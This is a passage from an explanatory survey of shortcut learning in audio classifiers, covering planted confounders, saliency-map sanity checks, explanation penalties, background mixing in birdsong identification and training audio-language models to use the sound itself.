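All four methods favoured the frequencies with the most energy, so their agreement is not strong evidence of faithfulness. A map of each band's loudness might also have scored well, so it would be a useful comparison.

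### Planted shortcuts

Bolaños and colleagues also tested whether explanations can reveal a *planted shortcut*, a confounder that researchers add so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They added a cough at a random point in every recording labelled "happy" in IEMOCAP, a dataset of emotional speech. A network trained on the original recordings recognised happiness with an AUC of 0.761, and one trained on the recordings with coughs reached 0.943.

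The random forest explanations of the second network located the coughs with an average AUC of 0.92. Bolaños and colleagues conclude that the explanations would expose the problem even to a developer who didn't know about it. This seems plausible for a brief, audible sound that doesn't belong in the recording, but nobody tested it on such a developer. In the example they show, the network trained without coughs also gave the cough some importance. They think this is reasonable because the network had probably processed very few coughs in training. An auditor who saw only that explanation might wrongly suspect that the network had learned a shortcut.

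#### Noise in recordings of poultry

Madabushi and colleagues planted a different kind of shortcut by adding continuous high-frequency noise to every recording of unhealthy poultry. Their method, AGRI-Fidelity, aims to distinguish such noise from brief sounds of illness. They trained four networks of different designs and used integrated gradients to map which parts of each recording most influenced each network. They counted the spectrogram cells where the maps overlapped, then shifted each map in time by a random amount and counted again. The *false discovery rate* is the average count after shifting divided by the original count.

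Suppose all four maps highlight the same cough, which lasts a tenth of the recording. Before shifting, they overlap for 0.1 of the recording. After random shifts, they overlap for about 0.1⁴, or 0.0001, of it, so the rate is about 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001. If they all highlight a constant noise instead, shifting doesn't change the overlap and the rate is 1.

The researchers treated a rate that stayed near 1 as a sign of a shortcut. This flagged 81 of the 121 unhealthy recordings, all of which had the noise, and 19 of the 139 healthy ones, for a recall of 66.9%. The paper reports a precision of 80.6%, but these counts give 81%.

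Planting a shortcut doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. Three of the four networks were more accurate on the recordings with planted noise than on a denoised version of the dataset, but the fourth was slightly less accurate. Removing the agreed regions from the flagged unhealthy recordings lowered the networks' confidence by an average of 0.45 to 0.85, which is some further evidence that they used the noise. The healthy recordings are also a doubtful comparison, because a network that uses the noise can identify them by the absence of noise.

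Madabushi and colleagues also compared four listenable explanation methods on these recordings. Fidelity is how much the model's confidence falls when the part that the explanation highlights is removed. Reliability is high when the false discovery rate is low.

| Method | Fidelity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLIME | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| LMAC-TD | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Listen to Interpret | 0.56 | 0.35 |
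| CoughLIME, a version of LIME for coughs | 0.15 | 0.67 |

CoughLIME scored highest on reliability and by far the lowest on fidelity. According to the researchers, it often highlighted brief sounds instead of the constant noise. If the model relied on the noise, CoughLIME's explanations would have helped hide the shortcut despite their high reliability score.

The reliability score relies on real signs of disease being brief and confounders being constant. It would pass a shortcut that always occurs at the same moment, such as the silence at the start of real speech in ASVspoof, and it would reject a genuine symptom that lasted throughout a recording. It suits barns with constant fan noise, but it isn't a general test for shortcuts.

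### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

If a saliency map shows what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this on image classifiers in two ways. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that there was no real connection between images and labels to learn, and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the shuffled labels.

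Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, because their maps stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without a trained model. The maps look convincing because people also care about the outlines of objects.

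When the network's weights were randomized, the signs of the integrated-gradients scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero. Yet the outline of a bird in the picture was still visible, because the method multiplies each gradient by the input. An integrated-gradients map of a spectrogram could similarly show the harmonics of a voice even if the network had learned nothing about voices.

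A method that fails these checks is unsuitable for finding faults in a model. Passing shows only that the map depends on the model in some way, since a map could change completely when the weights change and still fail to show the shortcut.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated both kinds of check and extended them to text. The audio studies above tested explanations in other ways, so their results don't show which methods would pass these checks on spectrograms. The checks would be easy to run on an audio network, since the first kind only requires replacing the network's weights.

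### Shortcuts that the user does not suspect

Some of the same researchers later tested whether explanations help people find a shortcut they don't already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

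They also checked that each model had learned the shortcut by adding the planted signal to images the model had assigned to other classes and counting how often it switched to the class that went with the signal. They called a model "spurious" if it switched more than 85% of the time and "normal" if it switched less than 10% of the time.

When the researchers knew about the planted signal and examined images that contained it, attribution maps could reveal the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. On images without the signal, the methods could not conclusively distinguish models that relied on it from normal ones. Some attribution maps also gave false alarms, highlighting the signal when the model ignored it.

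The result for images without the signal is partly unavoidable, since a map can't highlight a tag that isn't there. An auditor with access to the training data would have images that contain the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the source tag in the horse pictures by sorting maps of such images.

A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, tested whether explanations help people detect a model's reliance on spurious signals. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. They were given SmoothGrad, concept activation, a list of influential training images, or no explanation, and only some were warned about possible spurious signals. None of the explanations helped participants who hadn't been warned. Among those who had, only concept activation helped, and only when the signal was visible.

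*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious correlations. Both positions can be right, because an explanation may contain a detectable trace of a shortcut that people still overlook.

The audio tests with planted coughs, poultry noise and drums that accompanied every guitar resemble the part of the 2022 study in which the researchers knew the signal. These tests scored explanations against a shortcut their researchers had chosen, so they don't answer the question the study put to its participants. The result for blur is a reason for caution because many audio confounders, such as room echo or file-format traces, also affect a whole recording without forming a distinct object.

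### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

One reply to these results is that an explanation doesn't have to be right if researchers use it only to suggest what to test, because a wrong one wastes only one experiment. Becker and colleagues used their maps this way. They guessed from the maps that a network recognised a speaker's sex from low frequencies, then changed those frequencies to check.

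An explanation method used this way can also be useful even if it misses the shortcut in most recordings. If each map had a one in three chance of revealing the shortcut, independently of the others, ten maps would reveal it at least once 98% of the time. LIME's success rate of less than half would then be good enough, as long as the person reading the maps recognised the shortcut when it appeared.

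Some explanation methods miss the same thing in every recording. Integrated gradients with a silent baseline always gives digital silence a score of zero, so looking at more maps won't help show that a model relies on it. If the explanations miss a shortcut, researchers also have no hypothesis to test. A suspicious explanation is therefore worth following up, but normal-looking explanations don't justify trusting a model.

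The advice Adebayo and colleagues gave in 2022 has a similar limit. To confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, they recommend computing attributions for the class associated with the suspected signal, using inputs that contain it. Researchers must therefore already suspect a particular signal, and they may have to identify it by other means. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues, for example, came to suspect infrasound by reading the program that computed the features.

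Planted shortcuts can show whether an explanation method has this blind spot. Before trusting maps that don't highlight silence in a fake speech detector, a researcher could train a second detector on recordings with a silence of known length added to one class, confirm by an intervention that it uses the silence, and check whether the maps highlight it. If they don't, the first detector's maps are not evidence that it ignores silence.

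## Training models to use the intended signal

To stop a model from learning a suspected shortcut, researchers can retrain it with the suspected cue blocked. They then compare the old and new versions on a test in which the cue no longer predicts the label. If the new version does better, blocking the cue probably helped it learn something more useful. If it does no better than guessing, the training data may contain little else that predicts the label, or the model may have failed to learn it.

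### Penalising the wrong explanation

A neural network learns by adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Usually the loss depends only on the answers. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term that depends on the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one input value changed slightly. A person first marks the parts of each training example that should not matter, and the network then pays a penalty for large gradients there. The loss is

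*L* = −Σₙ Σₖ *y*ₙₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σᵢ (*A*ₙᵢ · ∂/∂*x*ₙᵢ Σₖ log *ŷ*ₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

- The first term is the usual classification error. *y*ₙₖ is 1 if example *n* belongs to class *k* and 0 otherwise, and *ŷ*ₙₖ is the probability that the network gives to that class.
- The second term is the penalty on explanations. *x*ₙᵢ is the *i*th input value of example *n*, and the mask *A*ₙᵢ is 1 if the annotator marked that value as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.
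- The third term discourages large weights θⱼ, as in much ordinary training.
- λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms.

Ross and colleagues penalize large gradients on inputs marked irrelevant. They decided against requiring large gradients on relevant inputs because a confident network can properly have small gradients there, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be. They also chose a penalty over deleting the marked inputs because annotators make mistakes. Unannotated examples have a mask of zeros, so they don't affect the penalty.

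The logarithm in the second term keeps the penalty effective when the network is confident. Suppose a network with two classes computes a score, converts it into a probability, and adds 2 to the score for each unit of hum. At a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the probability with respect to hum is only 2 × 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, so penalising it would achieve little. The gradient of the summed logarithms is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.99), or −1.96. At a probability of 0.5, however, the gradients for the two classes cancel and the penalty is zero. Ross and colleagues chose the logarithm because it performed best in practice.

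#### Experiments with known decoys

Ross and colleagues tested the method on images and tables with misleading cues. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each image in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. A network trained in the usual way scored 99.6% on the training set but only 55% on the test set. With the squares masked, its test accuracy matched the 96% that the same kind of network gets on ordinary MNIST.

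In a test on tabular data, the researchers joined measurements of iris flowers to unrelated measurements of breast tumours, so that either set alone could predict the label. The ordinary network averaged 92% accuracy over 350 random splits, but 81% when they removed the iris measurements from the test set. Networks trained with a penalty for relying on the iris measurements scored almost the same with or without them.

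The penalty needed few annotations in a simpler test with coloured 5 × 5 images. Two rules predicted the class equally well, one about the corners and the other about the top row, and the ordinary network always learned the corner rule. Masking the corners in about 1,000 examples, or 5% of the dataset, made the network learn the top-row rule. Fifty masked examples were enough if every training batch included some of them.

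In all three cases, the researchers knew what the decoy was and could mask the inputs it occupied. The MNIST result is convincing because the test set removed the link between shade and digit but left the digits unchanged. Neither the training score nor a map of the gradients could have shown that the network now recognized the digits properly.

#### Searching for other rules without a mask

If nobody knows which inputs are irrelevant, Ross and colleagues let the first model choose the mask for the second:

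1. Train a model with no mask.
2. Mark every input whose gradient is at least a chosen fraction, often 0.67, of the largest gradient.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked inputs.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the mask, and repeat until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing.

An expert then inspects the models and picks the one with the best reasons. On the digits with grey squares, the second model reached normal accuracy, although some later ones began using the squares again. On the flower and tumour data, later models did worse in training but better when tested without the iris measurements. The researchers also tried the search on newsgroup messages about atheism and Christianity. Successive models relied on different words and mostly kept their training accuracy, but their test accuracy was unstable.

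The search can show that a dataset allows several rules, but it penalises the strongest cue even when that cue is legitimate. If a rhythm classifier already used the rhythm, the second round would penalise it for doing so. The expert also has to judge from the gradients whether a model is using a good reason, which is hard on a spectrogram.

### Small gradients and hidden dependence

A gradient describes how a network's output changes very close to one input. Suppose hum is either absent (0) or present (1) in every training recording, and the output is flat near both values but rises steeply at 0.5. The gradient with respect to hum is zero on every training example, so the penalty on this gradient is also zero, even though adding or removing the hum changes the output.

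An alternative is to change the irrelevant part by a realistic amount during training and require the same answer. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) compares this approach with penalties on explanations. All but one of the perturbation methods matched or beat the penalties on every benchmark, and on two real-world datasets they raised accuracy for the group of examples with the lowest accuracy by 3–10%. Combining the two approaches worked better still. Perturbation requires a way to change the irrelevant part without damaging the rest, which is one reason Ross and colleagues preferred gradients. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) also considers penalties on other kinds of explanation, including decision trees and abstract concepts inside a network.

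For sound, a mask must also be in a form that can isolate the cue. A steady hum affects every sample of a waveform, so an annotator could not mark it without marking the music as well. *Right on Time* (2024), which covers time series in general, addresses this by computing integrated gradients over time, converting them into frequencies, and letting people mark irrelevant parts in time or frequency. A person could mark the hum's frequency or the first half-second of a file. But a penalty on integrated gradients with a silent baseline could never discourage a fake speech detector from using digital silence, because digital silence always scores zero. A mask also could not separate the singer's identity from the melody.

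### Removing a cue from the training recordings

Most audio researchers have taken the simpler approach of changing the training data. They can trim silence from speech, filter out infrasound, or balance the groups, as the COVID-19 researchers did when they matched volunteers by symptoms.

Elabid and Arar's silence experiment shows the usual trade-off. Training on trimmed speech made their detector better on trimmed recordings but worse on untrimmed ones. Anyone who tested it only on untrimmed recordings would conclude that trimming had made the detector worse.

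Removal can also fail unnoticed, as may have happened when Rodríguez-Algarra filtered the infrasound in GTZAN's training recordings. Balancing also discards data, and a model trained on the smaller set may do worse for that reason alone.

### Mixing backgrounds in recordings of birds

Another way to stop a model from relying on a cue is to spread the cue over all the classes. Stowell, Petrusková and colleagues (2019) did this in *Automatic acoustic identification of individuals in multiple species*, with classifiers that recognise individual birds by their song. A male that holds a territory sings in the same place every day, so if one territory is near a river, a classifier can identify its owner by the sound of water.

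The researchers cut their field recordings into foreground clips, in which the bird sang, and background clips, in which it was quiet. People usually throw the second kind away. Stowell and colleagues used them in two ways:

- **In training,** they mixed each foreground clip with a background clip from every other bird, which multiplied the size of the training set by the number of birds.
- **In testing,** they mixed each foreground clip with a background clip from one other bird, and measured how much the classifier's scores changed.

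Suppose there are three birds, A, B and C, with one training clip each. Before mixing, the background always identifies the singer. Adding each of the other birds' backgrounds to each clip gives six mixed clips, for a total of nine. In a clip with the backgrounds of both A and B, either bird may be singing. A rule that used only backgrounds would be right on the three unmixed clips and, on average, half of the six mixed ones, or six of the nine. The song identifies the singer in all nine. Mixing therefore makes the background a worse cue than the song, but still a useful one, because each bird's own background is present whenever it sings.

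#### Results for three species

The study covered 13 chiffchaffs, 16 little owls and 10 tree pipits. Little owls have a simple, stable call. Tree pipits combine a stable set of syllables in varying orders, and chiffchaffs change their syllables over time. The test recordings came from later days or years than the training recordings. The random forest classifier received either ordinary spectrogram features or features learned from the recordings without labels.

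For chiffchaffs tested within the same year, every version had an AUC above 0.85. Across all the chiffchaff tests, mixing backgrounds improved the AUC, but the improvement was barely significant (*p* = 0.048). Mixing had a much clearer effect on stability, since the classifier's scores changed far less when the researchers added another bird's background to the test clips.

Mixing also gave the classifier many more training examples, which might have helped by itself. To separate this effect from that of the mixing, the researchers built a training set of the original size, half from original clips and half from mixed ones. With learned features, the AUC was 0.926, as good as with the enlarged set.

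Stowell and colleagues compared a basic classifier with an improved one on all three species. The improved classifier did better in most cases, but it used both mixed training clips and learned features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixing. Adding another bird's background to the test clips seriously harmed only the basic classifier's performance on chiffchaffs within one year, and the improved classifier avoided that loss.

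The results were less reassuring for background clips, in which the bird is silent. A classifier that relies on song should do no better than chance on these. Performance was at chance for tree pipits, but stayed close to an AUC of 0.70 for chiffchaffs within one year. The chiffchaff training and test recordings were only a day apart, compared with weeks for the pipits, so the backgrounds had less time to change. The improved classifier was no better than the basic one at identifying birds from these clips, which supports the researchers' view that its gains came from the song, but it still retained some information about the place. The test with added backgrounds can miss this because the bird's own background remains in the clip.

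Recordings from a later year are a stricter test, and the AUC for chiffchaffs on these was only about 0.60. But a chiffchaff's syllables change almost completely between years, so the intended signal may have disappeared along with the familiar background. The drop therefore doesn't show that the classifier had relied on the background.

### Training audio-language models to listen

Audio-language models can often answer a question about a recording from the question's wording alone. Further training on questions that can be answered this way may make the models rely more on wording. *AudioRSI* (2026) points out that the usual reward for a correct answer gives a lucky guess as much credit as an answer based on careful listening.

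#### Choosing questions that need the sound

He, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness*, filtered the training questions. They had a language model write 571,118 multiple-choice questions about existing recordings, instructing it to make them impossible to answer without the audio. They gave the questions to three audio-language models, replacing each recording with 30 seconds of silence. For 54.8% of the questions, at least two of the models still answered correctly. The researchers classed these questions as weakly dependent on audio and the rest as strongly dependent. Three models guessing independently among four options would put about 16% of questions in the weak group by luck, so most questions in that group must contain clues to the answer.

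The researchers first trained Qwen2.5-Omni to reproduce the correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering correctly.

| Questions in stage one, then stage two | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 71.0% | 56.7% | 60.6% |
| Mixed, then mixed | 74.4% | 64.9% | 69.2% |
| Mixed, then strong | 75.1% | 67.0% | 71.7% |
| Weak, then strong | 75.6% | 65.3% | 69.3% |

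*Accuracy on three benchmarks. MMSU tests the understanding of speech.*

The second and third rows give the fairest comparison because they have the same first stage. Using only strongly dependent questions in stage two added 0.7 to 2.5 points. It also improved scores on the benchmark questions that the three models had mostly failed to answer from silence, while a mixed second stage sometimes lowered those scores.

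The last row has the highest score on MMAU. In a smaller version of MMAU, 53.9% of the questions depended only weakly on audio, compared with about a third in the other two benchmarks. He et al. think the first stage of training worked well for MMAU because the questions used in that stage resembled MMAU's. If so, a model can come first on MMAU partly because its training gave it more practice on questions that don't require listening.

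The filter also depends on three particular models. A fourth might use clues in the wording that those three did not, and audio training can make a model better at answering without sound, as Foo and colleagues found with Audio Flamingo 3. The retrained model therefore needs its own test without audio.

#### Comparing intact and distorted sound

Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, changed the loss instead. They started from a method that trains a model to prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and added a term that compares the same right answer with intact and distorted audio:

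*L* = −log σ(β [log (π(*y* | *a*, *q*) / π₀(*y* | *a*, *q*)) − log (π(*y* | *a*′, *q*) / π₀(*y* | *a*′, *q*))]).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the correct answer *y*, and π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model. The question is *q*, the intact recording is *a*, and the distorted one is *a*′. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β was 0.2.

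Suppose the original model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 with either recording. If training raises both probabilities to 0.8, the two logarithms cancel and the loss is about 0.69. If the probability becomes 0.8 with the intact recording and 0.3 with the distorted one, the loss falls to about 0.60. Becoming more confident regardless of the audio therefore doesn't reduce this term. Another term keeps the probability of the correct answer from falling.

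Qwen2-Audio's accuracy rose from 56.0% to 70.0% on questions from a 2025 audio challenge, and from 55.6% to 83.0% on a benchmark that asks whether a named sound occurs in a clip. Most of the gain on the challenge questions may have little to do with comparing recordings. On the challenge's validation set, the full method scored 71.4% and the version without the comparison term scored 68.9%, so about 13 of the 15 points gained came from the rest of the training.

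The best distortion on the second benchmark was playing the recording backwards. This is odd because a reversed clip of a barking dog still contains a dog, so "yes" is still correct, yet the comparison term rewards the model for being less confident in that answer. The model could earn this reward by detecting that a recording sounds unnatural, without getting any better at recognising dogs.

*Don't Let the Video Speak* (2026) trains models that process video and sound together. It pairs the video from one clip with the audio track from another, then trains the model to prefer a description of what is on the audio track to a description of what is on the screen. Both clips are real recordings, and the correct description depends on which audio track the model receives.

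#### Rewarding references to the sound

*Audio-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning on tasks designed to encourage the use of audio evidence. The correct answers come from the tasks themselves, but the reward depends only on the final answer and its format. *Echo* (2026) also rewards a model for referring to particular segments of the recording, which made it refer to them more. But a model can refer to a segment more easily than it can base its answer on one. To test whether the answer depends on the segment, researchers would have to alter the segment and check whether the answer changed.

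Some models may already extract more from the audio than they use. In *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026) shifted a model's internal values as it answered, in a direction calculated by comparing audio with silence. This raised two models' accuracy on MMAU by up to 8 points without retraining.

### Testing the retrained model

When researchers block one cue, a model may switch to another that also predicts the label. Suppose an archive made its class 1 transfers on a machine that added both hum and hiss. If researchers block the hum and retrain, they could end up with any of the models below.

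| What the retrained model uses | Original test set | Hum swapped between classes | Another archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still the hum | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| The hiss | 93% | 93% | 50% |
| The rhythm | 85% | 85% | 80% |

*Invented figures. In the other archive, neither hum nor hiss is related to the class.*

The original test set favours the model that kept the hum shortcut. Swapping the hum reveals that model's reliance on it, but doesn't reveal that another model switched to hiss. The last column is the deciding test because it breaks the link between the labels and both cues while keeping the rhythm that the designers care about. The rhythm model's lower score in the first column is expected, since it no longer uses the hum. If the blocking had damaged its ability to use rhythm, its scores in the other two columns would also have suffered.

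Researchers also need to keep the test of whether a model uses the intended signal separate from the data they use to tune training. Ross et al. warn that a validation set with the same confounder as the training set may favour the wrong value of the penalty weight λ₁, since a weaker penalty lets the model keep a cue that still works on that set. They recommend increasing λ₁ until the penalty and the classification error are about equal in size, which requires no clean data. He et al. chose when to stop training by accuracy on an expanded version of the small MMAU test, in which more than half of the questions depend only weakly on audio. That choice could favour a model that guesses well from text.

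For audio-language models, the equivalent of testing on another archive is testing on new questions, each paired with two real recordings that have different correct answers. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both recordings. A model that uses only the text gives the same answer for both and scores zero, while random guessing among four options succeeds one time in 16. The two recordings should be similar in quality and source, or the model could learn to tell them apart by something other than the sound in question.
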